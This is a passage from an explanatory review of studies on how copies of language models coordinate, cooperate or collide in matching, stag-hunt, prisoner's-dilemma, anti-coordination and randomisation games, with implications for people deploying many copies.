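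One version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever RV stood in the list. Grok 3 chose the first option all 50 times, whatever its label. If every copy sees the list in the same order, either habit is enough for the copies to match. If each copy sees its own random order, perhaps because the software that builds the prompt doesn't sort the entries, copies of Command would still agree about 96% of the time. Copies of Grok 3 would agree only about a quarter of the time, no better than chance, because each would choose whichever option came first in its own list. A deployer who tested the two models only with a fixed order would miss this difference.

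Listing an option first does not always make models more likely to choose it. Satla and Nagaraj found that, across 711 combinations of model, task and set of labels, models chose the first option more often than chance in 265 and less often than chance in 211. The direction of the bias also varies within a product line. *SCOPE* (2025), a study of multiple-choice tests, reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to select the first of four options and Gemini 1.5 Pro the last.

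### Where people do better

The models shared default answers to the questions in these experiments. Aharon and colleagues used questions where which option stands out depends more on who is playing. They took them from a 2010 study by Nicholas Bardsley and others, who gave about 50 people in Amsterdam and about 50 in Nottingham 14 questions per city, each with a short list of options. Participants either picked an option freely, guessed what a partner had picked, or tried to match a partner who was also trying to match them.

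Aharon and colleagues put these questions to more than 20 models. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different random orders. The score is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

Their main analysis pooled seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When picking freely, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When trying to match, they did about as well as the people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than the people in Nottingham. The largest gaps were on three of the Nottingham questions.

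One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Another question offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing and a trophy as prizes. People chose money and agreed 87% of the time. The models tended to choose chocolate and agreed 54% of the time, slightly less often than when they picked freely.

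The remaining question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People chose Florida. The models almost always chose the first option listed, and because the order changed between runs, they ended up with different answers. Aharon and colleagues sorted the options by what might make them stand out, such as being unique, extreme or central. They found that the models' choices on the Nottingham questions also clustered on central options, while people chose a wider mix.

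A model can find an option distinctive for reasons that would occur to few people. Offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979, the only prime number in the list. Copies of one model can still match each other's choices this way if they all notice the same thing, but a model whose partner is a person is less likely to match.

Raising the reasoning setting of the two GPT-oss models from low to high, which makes them reason more before answering, did not improve agreement and sometimes reduced it. The larger model's logs often showed long, elaborate arguments that ended with the first option in the list. This is perhaps unsurprising, because when several options are equally good, more reasoning can't identify a best one, and a longer argument gives two copies more chances to diverge.

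### The "culture" prompt

Aharon and colleagues then tried to raise agreement by changing the prompt. Advising the models to choose the option most different from the others had little effect overall, as did listing the properties that make an option focal. A prompt about culture worked. The version for matching told the model that it was from Nottingham, that its partner was another human from Nottingham, and that it should decide by what the two of them would like to do or obtain. Another version replaced Nottingham with Amsterdam and was otherwise identical.

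The scores below are for two families of models. Each score combines results from two or three closely related models, so it is closer to play between copies than the score for the pool of seven is.

| | People | Llama | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, matching | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
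| Nottingham, picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, matching | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

The prompt raised agreement in every row, including the picking rows, where the models had no partner to match. For Qwen, it raised agreement more in picking than in matching. This suggests that the prompt works mainly by changing the default, rather than by helping the models predict a partner. The prompt gives a city and a way of life, so fewer of the options seem natural.

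On the question about times of the week, the culture prompt raised agreement to about 95%, nearly all of it on Saturday night. It had no effect on the question about states, where the advice to choose the most different option worked better because Ontario is the only place on the list outside the United States. Models given that advice matched about as often as people did, but on Ontario instead of Florida. So a deployer can't assume that a prompt that raises agreement will lead models to agree on the answer a human colleague would expect.

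The culture prompt can also fail when a model relies too heavily on local facts. With its reasoning set to high, the larger GPT-oss model often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. It chose red from a list of colours because that is the club's colour. Those are reasonable answers for someone from Nottingham, but the people of Nottingham had mostly chosen 2000 as the year.

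### A new model can bring a new default

When deployers leave the same choice open, the model's default settles it the same way for all of them. The developer probably doesn't know which option that is, and a deployer may not know there was a choice, because the job works anyway.

The arrangement is most likely to fail when the model changes. Huang and Liu's results for three Qwen3 models show what can happen. For a number between 1 and 30, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.79. A later variant of the same size gave it 0.82, so that update didn't change the default. But the larger Qwen3-8B slightly favored 15, giving it a probability of 0.53 and 17 a probability of 0.47.

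If copies drew their answers from these probabilities, two copies of Qwen3-4B would agree at least 62% of the time, two copies of Qwen3-8B about half the time, and one copy of each between 37% and 48% of the time. A deployer moving from the smaller model to the larger would see agreement fall, and it would be lower still while both were running side by side. The drop could be much larger if each model had a stronger default. If the old model nearly always writes output.csv and the new one nearly always writes results.csv, each works well with its own copies, and the job fails only during the changeover or when a new copy looks for a file that an old one left behind.

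## Which equilibrium copies choose when payoffs differ

Two copies that need a common file name do equally well with results.csv or output.csv. In the stag hunt, both earn less if they settle on the rabbit instead of the stag, and in the battle of the sexes, the choice of restaurant decides which copy earns more. Habits from training can still determine which equilibrium the copies choose in games like these. But the copies can also reason about the payoffs, and perhaps about the fact that their partner is a copy too.

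### Copies that know they are playing copies

In August 2026, Sinishaw and colleagues tested 13 models in about 53,000 one-shot games. They told each copy that its counterparts ran the same model, and in the two-player games they showed it the payoff table and told it to maximise its own reward. The copies could not communicate or learn from earlier rounds. Two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, are hosted on their providers' servers. The other eleven are small open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

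There were seven kinds of two-player game: matching, anti-coordination, stag hunt, battle of the sexes, chicken, prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which both players benefit from a contribution but only the contributor pays for it. Each player had between two and ten actions. A copy stated a probability for every action, and Sinishaw and colleagues used the two copies' probabilities to work out their expected joint payoff, a. They then converted it to a score:

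s = (a − N) / (O − N) if a ≥ N

s = (a − N) / (N − W) if a < N

N is the joint payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium (one in which both players follow the same strategy). O and W are the joint payoffs in the best and worst cells of the table. Copies score 0 if their joint payoff is N, 1 if it is O and −1 if it is W.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in matching, anti-coordination, stag hunt and chicken, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three.

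The open-weight models' scores depended heavily on the game. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt and the public goods game. Most of the eleven models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma and close to 0 in chicken. In anti-coordination, several fell below −0.5 because copies that reason alike tend to choose the same action. Some also did very badly in the battle of the sexes. Akata, Schulz and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that earlier models also did poorly in this game, though they played the repeated prisoner's dilemma particularly well.

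Larger models did not reliably score higher. Mistral 7B, for instance, usually did better than DeepSeek-R1 14B, which is twice as large. Adding actions made little difference to the scores, at least with two players.

### What it takes to beat Nash

Sinishaw and colleagues describe a positive score as beating the Nash benchmark, but this is harder in some games than in others. The table below applies their formula to two-action games, using the payoffs from earlier sections rather than theirs. The last column gives the score of two copies that each choose an action by tossing a fair coin.

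| Game | What scores 0 | What scores 1 | Two fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Both toss coins | Same choice | 0 |
| Anti-coordination | Both toss coins | Different choices | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt rabbit | Both hunt stag | −0.25 |
| Battle of the sexes (3, 2) | Mixed equilibrium | Meeting at either place | 0.04 |
| Chicken | Mixed equilibrium | Both swerve | −0.20 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | Both cooperate | 0.63 |

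Copies that both hunt the stag "beat Nash" only by choosing the better of two equilibria. The result is still informative because the stag is the riskier choice, and with these payoffs a score of 0.7 means that each copy hunts it about 92% of the time. But a copy can make this choice without superrationality, just by recognizing that 10 is more than 7 and expecting its partner to do the same.

The prisoner's dilemma is different because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, so a positive score there measures a willingness to depart from equilibrium. But random play also produces a positive score. If only one player defects, the two still earn 5 between them, compared with 2 if both defect, so players who choose by coin toss score 0.63. The open-weight models' scores of 0.2 to 0.65 are therefore weak evidence that their copies cooperated on purpose.

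For the battle of the sexes, the score adds the two copies' payoffs together, so meeting at A and meeting at B both score 1, and the score doesn't show which copy gets the larger share. It does show how often the copies met. With payoffs of 3 and 2, GPT-5.6 Luna's score would mean that its copies met between 72% and 79% of the time. Gemma 4 e4B's score of −0.88 would mean that its copies met about 6% of the time and almost always went to their own favourites.

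Another weakness of the matching games is that rotating the labels does not fully rule out habit, because two copies that see the same rotated table will still match if both choose the first option. High scores in anti-coordination are harder to attribute to habit, since copies with one shared policy cannot average above 0 unless they use their player numbers.

### Teams of copies

Sinishaw and colleagues also put copies into two teams of two or three members each. They left out Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two models that did best in pairs, because every game needed a separate call for each agent, which made the hosted models too expensive.

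With two actions to choose from, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored highest in almost every kind of team game. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51 in a congestion game, where payoffs fall as more agents use the same resource, and 0.59 in a threshold game, where teams earn a reward only if each reaches its own target number of agents. Every model scored above 0 in the threshold game. In a coordination game that paid both teams more when they split their members between the actions in similar proportions, those two models scored only 0.13.

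With three actions, the two highest-scoring models stayed clearly above 0 only in the threshold game, where Gemma 4 e4B scored 0.24 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.21. In the coordination game, Gemma 4 e4B's score fell from 0.13 to −0.12. The other models scored below 0 in nearly every kind of game.

Sinishaw and colleagues call this a collapse, a word that fits the two leading models better than the rest. Eight of the eleven models already scored below 0 in the coordination and congestion games with two actions, and in a game that depended on the highest effort anyone made. Their lowest score was −0.49 with two actions, and most of them scored between −0.07 and −0.26 with three.

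One explanation they suggest is that a third action gives a team many more ways to divide up. A team of three can split between two actions in 4 ways and between three actions in 10, so two such teams face a payoff table with 100 cells instead of 16. The size of the table can't be the whole problem, because a two-player game with ten actions also has 100 cells and the models handled those games. Predicting how several teammates will divide up may be harder than predicting what one partner will do.

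### Telling a copy who its partner is

Every copy in these games knew that it was playing copies, so we can't tell from the scores whether this knowledge helped. Ballestero and colleagues tested this and found the small effect mentioned earlier. Their usual prompt already described the partner as "another LLM". Calling it an identical copy instead raised the agreement rate by 1.7 percentage points when the copies had to match and lowered it by 2.0 points when they had to differ, with a standard error of 0.5 points in each case. Both changes are improvements, but small compared with the average agreement rates of 72% and 27%.

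In their reasoning, models that had to match a copy wrote far more about finding an option that a rule singles out, and less about guessing what the partner would say by default. When they had to differ, they wrote more about choosing at random. The effect on choices may have been small partly because a model guessing what another language model would say already relies on its own habits. Copies also had no conflict of interest to overcome, because all the equilibria in these games have the same payoffs.

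Where there is such a conflict, a partner's name can matter more. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round a player received 10 points and contributed C of them to a pool. With total contributions of T, it earned

(10 − C) + 1.6T / 2.

Each player gets back only 0.8 points for every point they contribute, so in equilibrium both contribute nothing and earn 10 points each. If both contributed everything, they would earn 16 each.

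Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. The partner was always a different model. The table gives the change in the average contribution, in points per round, when a model believed it was playing itself. In the first two rows, both players were instructed either to put collective welfare first or to maximise their own payoff. The last two rows repeat the comparison with reworded prompts.

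| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Selfish | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Collective, reworded | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Selfish, reworded | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

If the models had reasoned as superrational players do, and cooperated because the other players were like them, contributions should have risen under both instructions. But in the original version, contributions rose under the selfish instruction and fell under the cooperative one. Most of this effect disappeared with the new prompts.

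It is hard to say why, because the second version changed several things at once. It no longer repeated the rules and the partner's name every round or asked for reasoning. The repetition may have made some models suspicious. In one of the original games, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it had received "the SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and its partner's identity.

The label "copy" may matter less than what a model infers from it. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. They found that when the other player's choices were correlated with their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. On this account, a model treats a copy differently only because it expects the copy to decide the same way.

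*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) treats information about how similar the players are as a separate way to reach cooperation without repeated play, binding agreements or changes to the payoffs. It relates this to theories that drop the standard Nash equilibrium assumption that other players' choices stay fixed when one player considers changing its own.

### Similar models without the label

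Similarity can also help models that don't reason about it. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, studied all 276 possible pairs of 23 open-weight models, including each model paired with itself. They fed the same texts to both models in a pair and compared their internal activations layer by layer to get a similarity score between 0 and 1. Models from the same family were not always similar. The least similar pair, at 0.106, was Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B.

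The pairs then played four games that reward cooperation or good prediction. In one, a player gives a one-word hint and their partner guesses the secret word. Potter and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which raising similarity from 0 to 1 is associated with 88% more correct guesses, 35% higher earnings in a public goods game, and 30% higher earnings in divide-a-dollar.

Divide-a-dollar is the closest of these to the battle of the sexes. Two players each demand a share of a dollar and get what they asked for only if the demands total no more than a dollar. Any two demands that total exactly a dollar form an equilibrium, so the game has many equilibria that favour different players. The players saw each other's choices and reasoning between rounds, so they could adjust to each other, unlike the copies in one-shot games.

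In the remaining game, each player tries to name two-thirds of the average of both players' numbers. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, so the players have no other equilibrium to select. Similarity had an effect of only 4.5% in this game.

Potter and colleagues had pairs of models brainstorm together before each model wrote its own story, biography, haiku or suggestion about holidays. More similar pairs produced fewer distinct results. For haiku, the fitted number of distinct poems out of ten was about 3.4 lower at a similarity of 1 than at 0. Writing quality showed no clear trend with similarity, so a deployer who wants a range of ideas may do better with a mixed team.

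The results are correlations, since nobody experimentally varied how alike a given pair was. Similarity remained the strongest predictor after Potter and colleagues controlled for identical pairs, shared families, shared tokenizers (the components that split text into units) and differences in size. It also still predicted earnings in the public goods game and divide-a-dollar after they controlled for how far apart the two players' choices were. The link was strongest for the models' early layers, which they think suggests that a shared grasp of words and meanings explains much of the link.

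### Differences between developers and generations

A deployer choosing a model would like to know whether it will cooperate in a stag hunt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. Two of the games were stag hunts. In the standard version, a player who hunts the stag earns 4 if the partner does too and 0 otherwise, while a player who hunts the hare earns 3 if the partner hunts the stag and 2 if the partner hunts the hare. The stag is therefore the better choice only if the partner hunts it with probability above 2/3. In the riskier version, the threshold is 3/4. The games also included two versions of the battle of the sexes, with payoffs of 10 and 7.

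Affonso reports one combined coordination rate for these and two other games, which ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across the models, with no systematic difference between developers. But the rate measures how often two players made the same choice, so it treats two players who both choose hare the same as two who both choose stag. It also includes matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. Models from different developers could therefore have similar rates and still choose different equilibria.

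Models from different developers and generations did differ in games where players are tempted to exploit each other, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the two models faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other models played only against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. The other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played one another and themselves, and their cooperation rates still ranged from 1.5% to 56.8%.

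Updates moved cooperation in opposite directions at different companies:

| OpenAI | Cooperation | Google | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

The OpenAI column is for small models, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time against fixed strategies. But a deployer who replaced one Mini model with the next could have turned a cooperative group of copies into one that hardly cooperates.

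Most of the 16 models cooperated with their own copies about as much as with other models, or more, although they were told only that they were playing "another player". They could have done this without recognising their copies. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, cooperated 68.5% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5.1% of the time after its partner had defected. Two players that both behave this way will usually do well together.

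### Thirty investors in one fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, built a larger game of the stag-hunt kind around a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom must decide whether to take their money out early. An investor who redeems gets 1. One who stays gets

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ measures how well the fund's investments are doing, from 0 to 1, and W is the number of investors who redeem. Each redemption hurts those who stay, because the fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay for it.

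Whatever the others do, an investor does better to redeem if θ is below a half and to stay if it is above roughly three quarters. In between there are two equilibria, one where all 30 investors stay and one where all 30 redeem. When θ is 0.6, for instance, an investor who stays earns 1.2 if nobody redeems but only about 0.79 if the other 29 do. At that value, staying pays more than redeeming as long as fewer than 20 of the others redeem.

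Anand and colleagues had copies of DeepSeek's R1 model play the investors, each in a separate call. Every copy got the same prompt, and the temperature was set to zero to remove randomness. All the copies chose the better option when one was clearly better, but when there were two equilibria, some stayed invested and others redeemed, which is not an equilibrium.

The copies' written reasoning suggests that they split because they held different beliefs about what the others would do. They correctly worked out how many redemptions would make staying a mistake. Some stayed because they expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for all. Others redeemed because they expected everyone to play safe, treated both choices as equally likely, or prepared for the worst. Anand and colleagues attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between calls, which were enough to switch the model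 from one line of argument to another. The share of copies that expected the best outcome grew as θ rose and staying required less trust in the others.

Q-learning agents coordinated better, though they are much simpler programs that start with no knowledge of a game and learn the value of each action by trial and error. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. This is the risk-dominant choice, the one that does best if every other investor decides by tossing a fair coin. But the comparison favours the Q-learners, because they had played 500,000 rounds together, while each copy of R1 decided once with no history.

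The Q-learners' agreement could also be harmful. When Anand and colleagues replaced the certain return with a gamble that had the same average, the Q-learners redeemed even at values of θ where staying was better whatever the others did. They learned from each default to avoid staying, and then tried it too rarely to discover their mistake. The copies of R1 compared average returns and behaved almost exactly as before.

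Giving the copies less information helped them coordinate. In another version, each investor received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the true value. Theory predicts a single equilibrium here, in which investors redeem if their estimate is below a threshold. All the copies now expected the others to follow a threshold rule, and total redemptions closely matched the prediction. At θ = 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed, but this time the split came from their different estimates.

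The wording of the prompt also affected the balance between the two equilibria. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and money and called the choices Action A and Action B, more copies expected the others to choose the better outcome, and fewer took the action equivalent to redeeming. The researchers suspect that training makes models cautious about financial risk, and that the original wording triggered this caution. If so, a deployer could push copies towards the worse equilibrium just by describing the choice as an investment.

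## Why copies collide when they must choose differently

Suppose two copies each need a server, and machines A, B and C are idle. Because the copies have the same weights and the same prompt, they tend to find the same reason to prefer one machine, and both pick A. Both computations fail. Each copy then reads the same error message, works out that the other must have picked A as well, and moves to B, where they collide again. A copy might foresee this second collision and skip to C, but the other copy will tend to do the same.

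Each step of this reasoning is sensible, but it fails because each copy's partner reaches the same conclusions. Copies can still choose differently by chance, but most models fall well short of the limits derived earlier. Sinishaw and colleagues reported anti-coordination scores below −0.5, which in a game with two options would mean colliding more than three times in four. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, found that 50 copies choosing daily between two identical roads switched almost in lockstep. Their trips averaged 96 minutes, compared with the 60.8 that coin tosses would have given.

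### Trying to be different

In the third arm of their experiment, Ballestero and colleagues asked the same twelve questions and rewarded people and models for giving a different answer from their partner.

| Chance that two answers agree | Picking | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 4% |
| Two copies, average of 16 models | 58% | 27% |
| Two different models, average | 36% | 8% |
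| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 39% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 11% |

Most copies responded to the reward, some of them strongly. Claude 4 Sonnet had some of the firmest default answers when it picked freely, yet its copies learned to avoid each other about as well as the average model's. Gemma 3 27B did not adjust at all. Even the best model's copies collided nearly three times as often as two people did.

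Reasoning helped more here than in matching. The ten models that reason before answering averaged 17%, and the other six averaged 44%, though Gemma accounts for much of the gap.

Copies still collide when they must differ because they avoid the obvious answer in similar ways. When the models picked a colour freely, 78% of their answers were blue and 2% were teal. When they had to differ, they moved away from blue, and teal rose to 26%. Asked for a geometric shape, they rarely said pentagon when picking freely, but it became their most common answer, at 20%, when they had to differ. Teal and pentagon are reasonable choices for an unusual answer, but the other copy is also choosing an unusual answer, and "a colour that few would think of" singles out an option almost as well as "the most obvious colour" does. People spread out more. When they had to differ, their most common colour was purple,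 at 12%.

Most models described a suitable strategy in their written reasoning, usually looking for an obscure answer. The share of reasoning that did so was 68 percentage points higher than in the picking arm, but agreement was only 31 points lower.

### Lists, temperature and personas

A shortage of ideas does not explain the collisions. Ballestero and colleagues asked the 14 models still available to list 100 valid answers to each question, or all of them if there were fewer, and then to draw one uniformly at random. Most models could list more than 90 valid answers to most questions.

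Two copies that both followed this procedure agreed 12% of the time, down from 26% for the same models in the original arm. Uniform random draws from lists of that length would agree only about 2% of the time, averaged over the twelve questions, so the models evidently preferred some entries on their own lists.

The procedure worked better when only one copy used it. When one copy drew from a list and the other simply tried to differ, they made the same choice 4% of the time, as low as the rate for two people. Giving the copies different instructions therefore helped more than asking both to be random.

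Ballestero and colleagues also ran ten models at the highest and lowest temperatures each allowed. The highest temperature lowered agreement in all three arms, so copies got better at differing and worse at matching. The lowest had the opposite effect. Even at the highest temperature, copies were still worse than people at differing and better at matching. Three other models produced unintelligible text at the extremes, which limits how far a deployer can raise or lower the temperature.

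Personas had a similar effect. In each run, the model had to answer as one of 50 people from the human sample, given that person's gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education. Copies of one model then behaved more like people but still collided significantly more often than people did. For pairs of different models, personas did not help them choose differently and made them worse at matching.

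### What a collision costs in hiring

Two copies can both say teal without doing any harm, but Ballestero and colleagues give a worked example, adapted from earlier research on hiring, in which a collision does harm. Two firms use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each firm can hire a quarter of the applicants. An agent has time to study either the applicants' CVs or their letters, and it gives each applicant a score equal to their true productivity (1 or 0) plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The two sources are equally informative.

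If both agents read the CVs, they make the same errors and rank the applicants in the same order. Together the firms have to hire the top half of that ranking, everyone with a score above 0.5, and 69% of those hires are highly productive.

If one agent reads the CVs and the other reads the letters, a good applicant with an unlucky CV gets a second chance at the other firm. Both firms can then raise their threshold to about 1.05 and still fill their places, and the productive share rises to 73%.

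This has the same structure as the server task, with a milder penalty. Agents that chose a source by coin toss would collide half the time and average 71%, while copies that all habitually read CVs would get 69% every time. Either firm could test its own agent thoroughly and find no fault, because the loss arises only when the other firm's agent reads the same source.

### Colliding, correcting and colliding again

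Copies answering a single question can collide only once, but Yuan and colleagues gave them repeated chances to collide in the eight-target task described earlier. In one version, the targets are balls on a table. The two copies reach at the same moment and have ten steps to clear the table. One copy working alone would need eight.

Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B never cleared the table when the temperature was zero. Telling one copy it was the Leader and the other it was the Follower made no difference, because those labels don't determine which balls each copy should take. Both copies reached for the same ball, saw the collision, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Yuan and colleagues call this the symmetry trap.

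A higher temperature separated the copies on some steps, but each remaining collision used up one of the ten steps. The same randomness hurt them in a second version of the task, where both copies had to lift heavy balls together.

Each copy can also try to predict what its partner will do and work around it. At a temperature of 0.7, this raised success from 41% to 73% when the copies had to choose differently. The predictions in that task were right only about 30% of the time, though, which is better than a random guess among eight targets, and they didn't improve when the copies could see each other's earlier moves. Predictions were right more than 90% of the time when both copies had to choose the same target, but copies already succeeded at that 97% of the time without predicting.

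A copy that expects its partner to take the red ball reaches for the blue one. Its partner makes the same prediction about it and also reaches for blue, so both predictions are wrong and the copies collide.

How often copies collide depends on the model. Copies of GPT-OSS-20B, with the same role names and no special method, succeeded 93% of the time when they had to choose differently. When they had to match, they succeeded 83% of the time, less often than Qwen's copies.

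### Deriving the same plan and taking different parts

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy called *Theory of Scene*, a set of instructions added to every copy's prompt that requires no further training. Each copy works out a plan for the whole team from what everyone can see, instead of predicting what its partner will do.

First the copy checks whether the roles already divide the work or the copies are working on the same targets. Then it determines whether each target requires all the copies at once, exactly one copy, or several stages in order. It puts the targets in an order that the other copies would also arrive at, such as the order in which the prompt lists them. If a target needs all the copies, the copy takes the first such target in that order. If a target needs exactly one copy, the copy takes the share its role assigns.

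In one run the table held four heavy balls and four light ones. Both copies reached for red, the first heavy ball on the list. Once only the four light balls were left (orange, purple, pink and brown), the Leader took orange because its share began with the first remaining ball. The role now affected the choice because both copies had derived a plan that used it.

Success rose from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6%, averaged over tasks that required the copies to differ, match or do both. The gain was largest on tasks that required both, where success rose from 54% to 99%. Yuan and colleagues also estimated δ, the distance between the two copies' policies on the first step, at 0.78 when the copies had to differ and 0 when they had to match.

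The remedy depends on the copies having something to tell them apart. With identical prompts and a temperature of zero, copies that followed the remedy correctly still succeeded in only 0.7% of the runs in which they had to choose differently. Numbering them A0 and A1 raised the success rate to 93%, and calling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100%. Without labels, copies run at a temperature of 1.0 succeeded only 11% of the time. Better reasoning is therefore unlikely to help much when a deployer launches every copy from one template, without a number or a role.

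It also weakens when the copies see the scene differently. When one copy saw the list of targets in reverse, success fell to 93% for matching and 83% for the mixed tasks. The copies often fell back on alphabetical order, which both could work out, but not always at the same time.

Shared reasoning can also produce shared mistakes. Yuan and colleagues had five copies harvest from a common pool in which whatever is left doubles each round, up to a maximum of 100 units, so taking half of a full pool each round is safe. The remedy raised the share of rounds that the pool survived from 32% to 85%. But when one scenario was extended to 120 rounds, half the runs had ended by round 12. They ended when the copies divided the whole pool among themselves instead of half of it. On the table of balls, the copies can correct an error like this in the next step, but they can't recover an empty pool because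 there is nothing left to double.

Equal division also gives no answer when each share is less than the minimum harvest. With 100 copies and a full pool, the safe share is half a unit each, but copies may harvest only whole units. Half of them would have to take one unit and the rest nothing, so they would need a rule for deciding which copies take nothing.

### Where copies find randomness

If the copies have no roles, they must choose at random to choose differently, and they are bad at it. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, Wang (2026) tested four models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Wang asked each to act as a magnetic spin, which points up or down with a probability that depends on its neighbours and the temperature of the material. Every model returned the more likely direction at every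 temperature. DeepSeek and Qwen did so after computing the correct probability in their reasoning. One reply gave the reason as "I have no random number generator here".

Two copies that treat a 60% chance as a certainty will always do the same thing. But when Wang supplied a random number, the models compared it with the probability and chose accordingly.

Models may also find a substitute for randomness in their prompt. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each copy in a group of four decided separately whether to take part in an activity. The penalty was the squared difference between the fraction that took part and the target of one third. Each prompt could include an identifier, a long string of digits like those software assigns to records and users.

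Copies of GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash usually read the identifier as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range, without being told to use it. When each copy had its own random identifier, this method gave an average penalty between 0.04 and 0.05, slightly better than the 0.056 that independent draws would give.

The same habit hurt the groups when all four copies shared one identifier. About 90% of the groups were then unanimous, compared with the roughly 20% expected from independent choices. The penalty rose to about 0.2, worse than the penalty of 0.11 if nobody had taken part. The shared prompt alone does not explain this for Sol, whose groups were unanimous only 39% of the time without an identifier, close to the rate expected by chance.

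Unique identifiers can fail too. One common format, UUIDv7, begins with the time of creation, so identifiers created in the same millisecond start alike and differ only in their later digits. At present, all new UUIDv7 identifiers fall in the lowest 1% of the range, and more than 90% of the copies therefore took part. A deployer who checked only that the identifiers were all different would have missed the problem.

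Ezaki and colleagues then told the copies to take part with probability 1/3, independently of one another. When the copies shared an identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. Giving each copy a private random number was far more reliable. In all 768 cases, the copy took part exactly when its number was below 1/3.

If exactly one of the four copies took part every time, the penalty would be 0.007, an eighth of what even perfectly random independent draws achieve. Numbering the copies from 1 to 4 makes this possible, but Sol's copies did not manage it. Copy 3 took part in every group, copy 1 in 92% of them, copy 4 in 34% and copy 2 in 2%.

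### Offering copies a die

Wang also gave the models a die, a tool that picks one of the options at random with probabilities the copy sets, and let them decide when to use it. Each copy held one of three roles and had six neighbours. Two neighbours with the same role were in conflict, and the goal was to have no conflicts.

The revealing case was a copy that had one conflict but would have two or three if it switched, because its other two roles were more crowded. No change by that copy alone would reduce the number of conflicts. This is called a local optimum, and if every copy stays put there, the team never reaches the goal.

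Claude Opus 5.5 rolled the die and left the local optimum in 21 of 96 queries. DeepSeek did so in 4 of 2,096 queries, GPT-6.2 Astra in none of 496, and Qwen in none of 2,096. Without the die, no model left. The weights Claude gave the die averaged 0.74 for staying, 0.26 for the role with one extra conflict and nearly zero for the worst role. When Wang asked for reasons in a separate test, all ten replies in which Claude left argued that the neighbour with the same role sees the same situation, so the conflict will remain if both stay.

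Wang then put 81 copies of each model on a grid. Claude's copies removed every conflict by round 22 from one starting arrangement and by round 34 from another. The other three models still had 17 to 22 conflicts after 40 rounds from the first arrangement. Claude's copies never rolled when they had no conflict, so they didn't disturb parts of the grid that were already solved.

Two successful runs would be weak evidence on their own, but the rates for single copies come from many more queries and support the same conclusion. A simple simulation using those rates solved the grid within 40 rounds 94% of the time for Claude and at most 8% of the time for the others. A more serious limitation is that neighbours on the grid never moved at the same time. The result therefore shows that a die can get copies out of a dead end, but it doesn't test whether two copies can avoid colliding when they move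 simultaneously.

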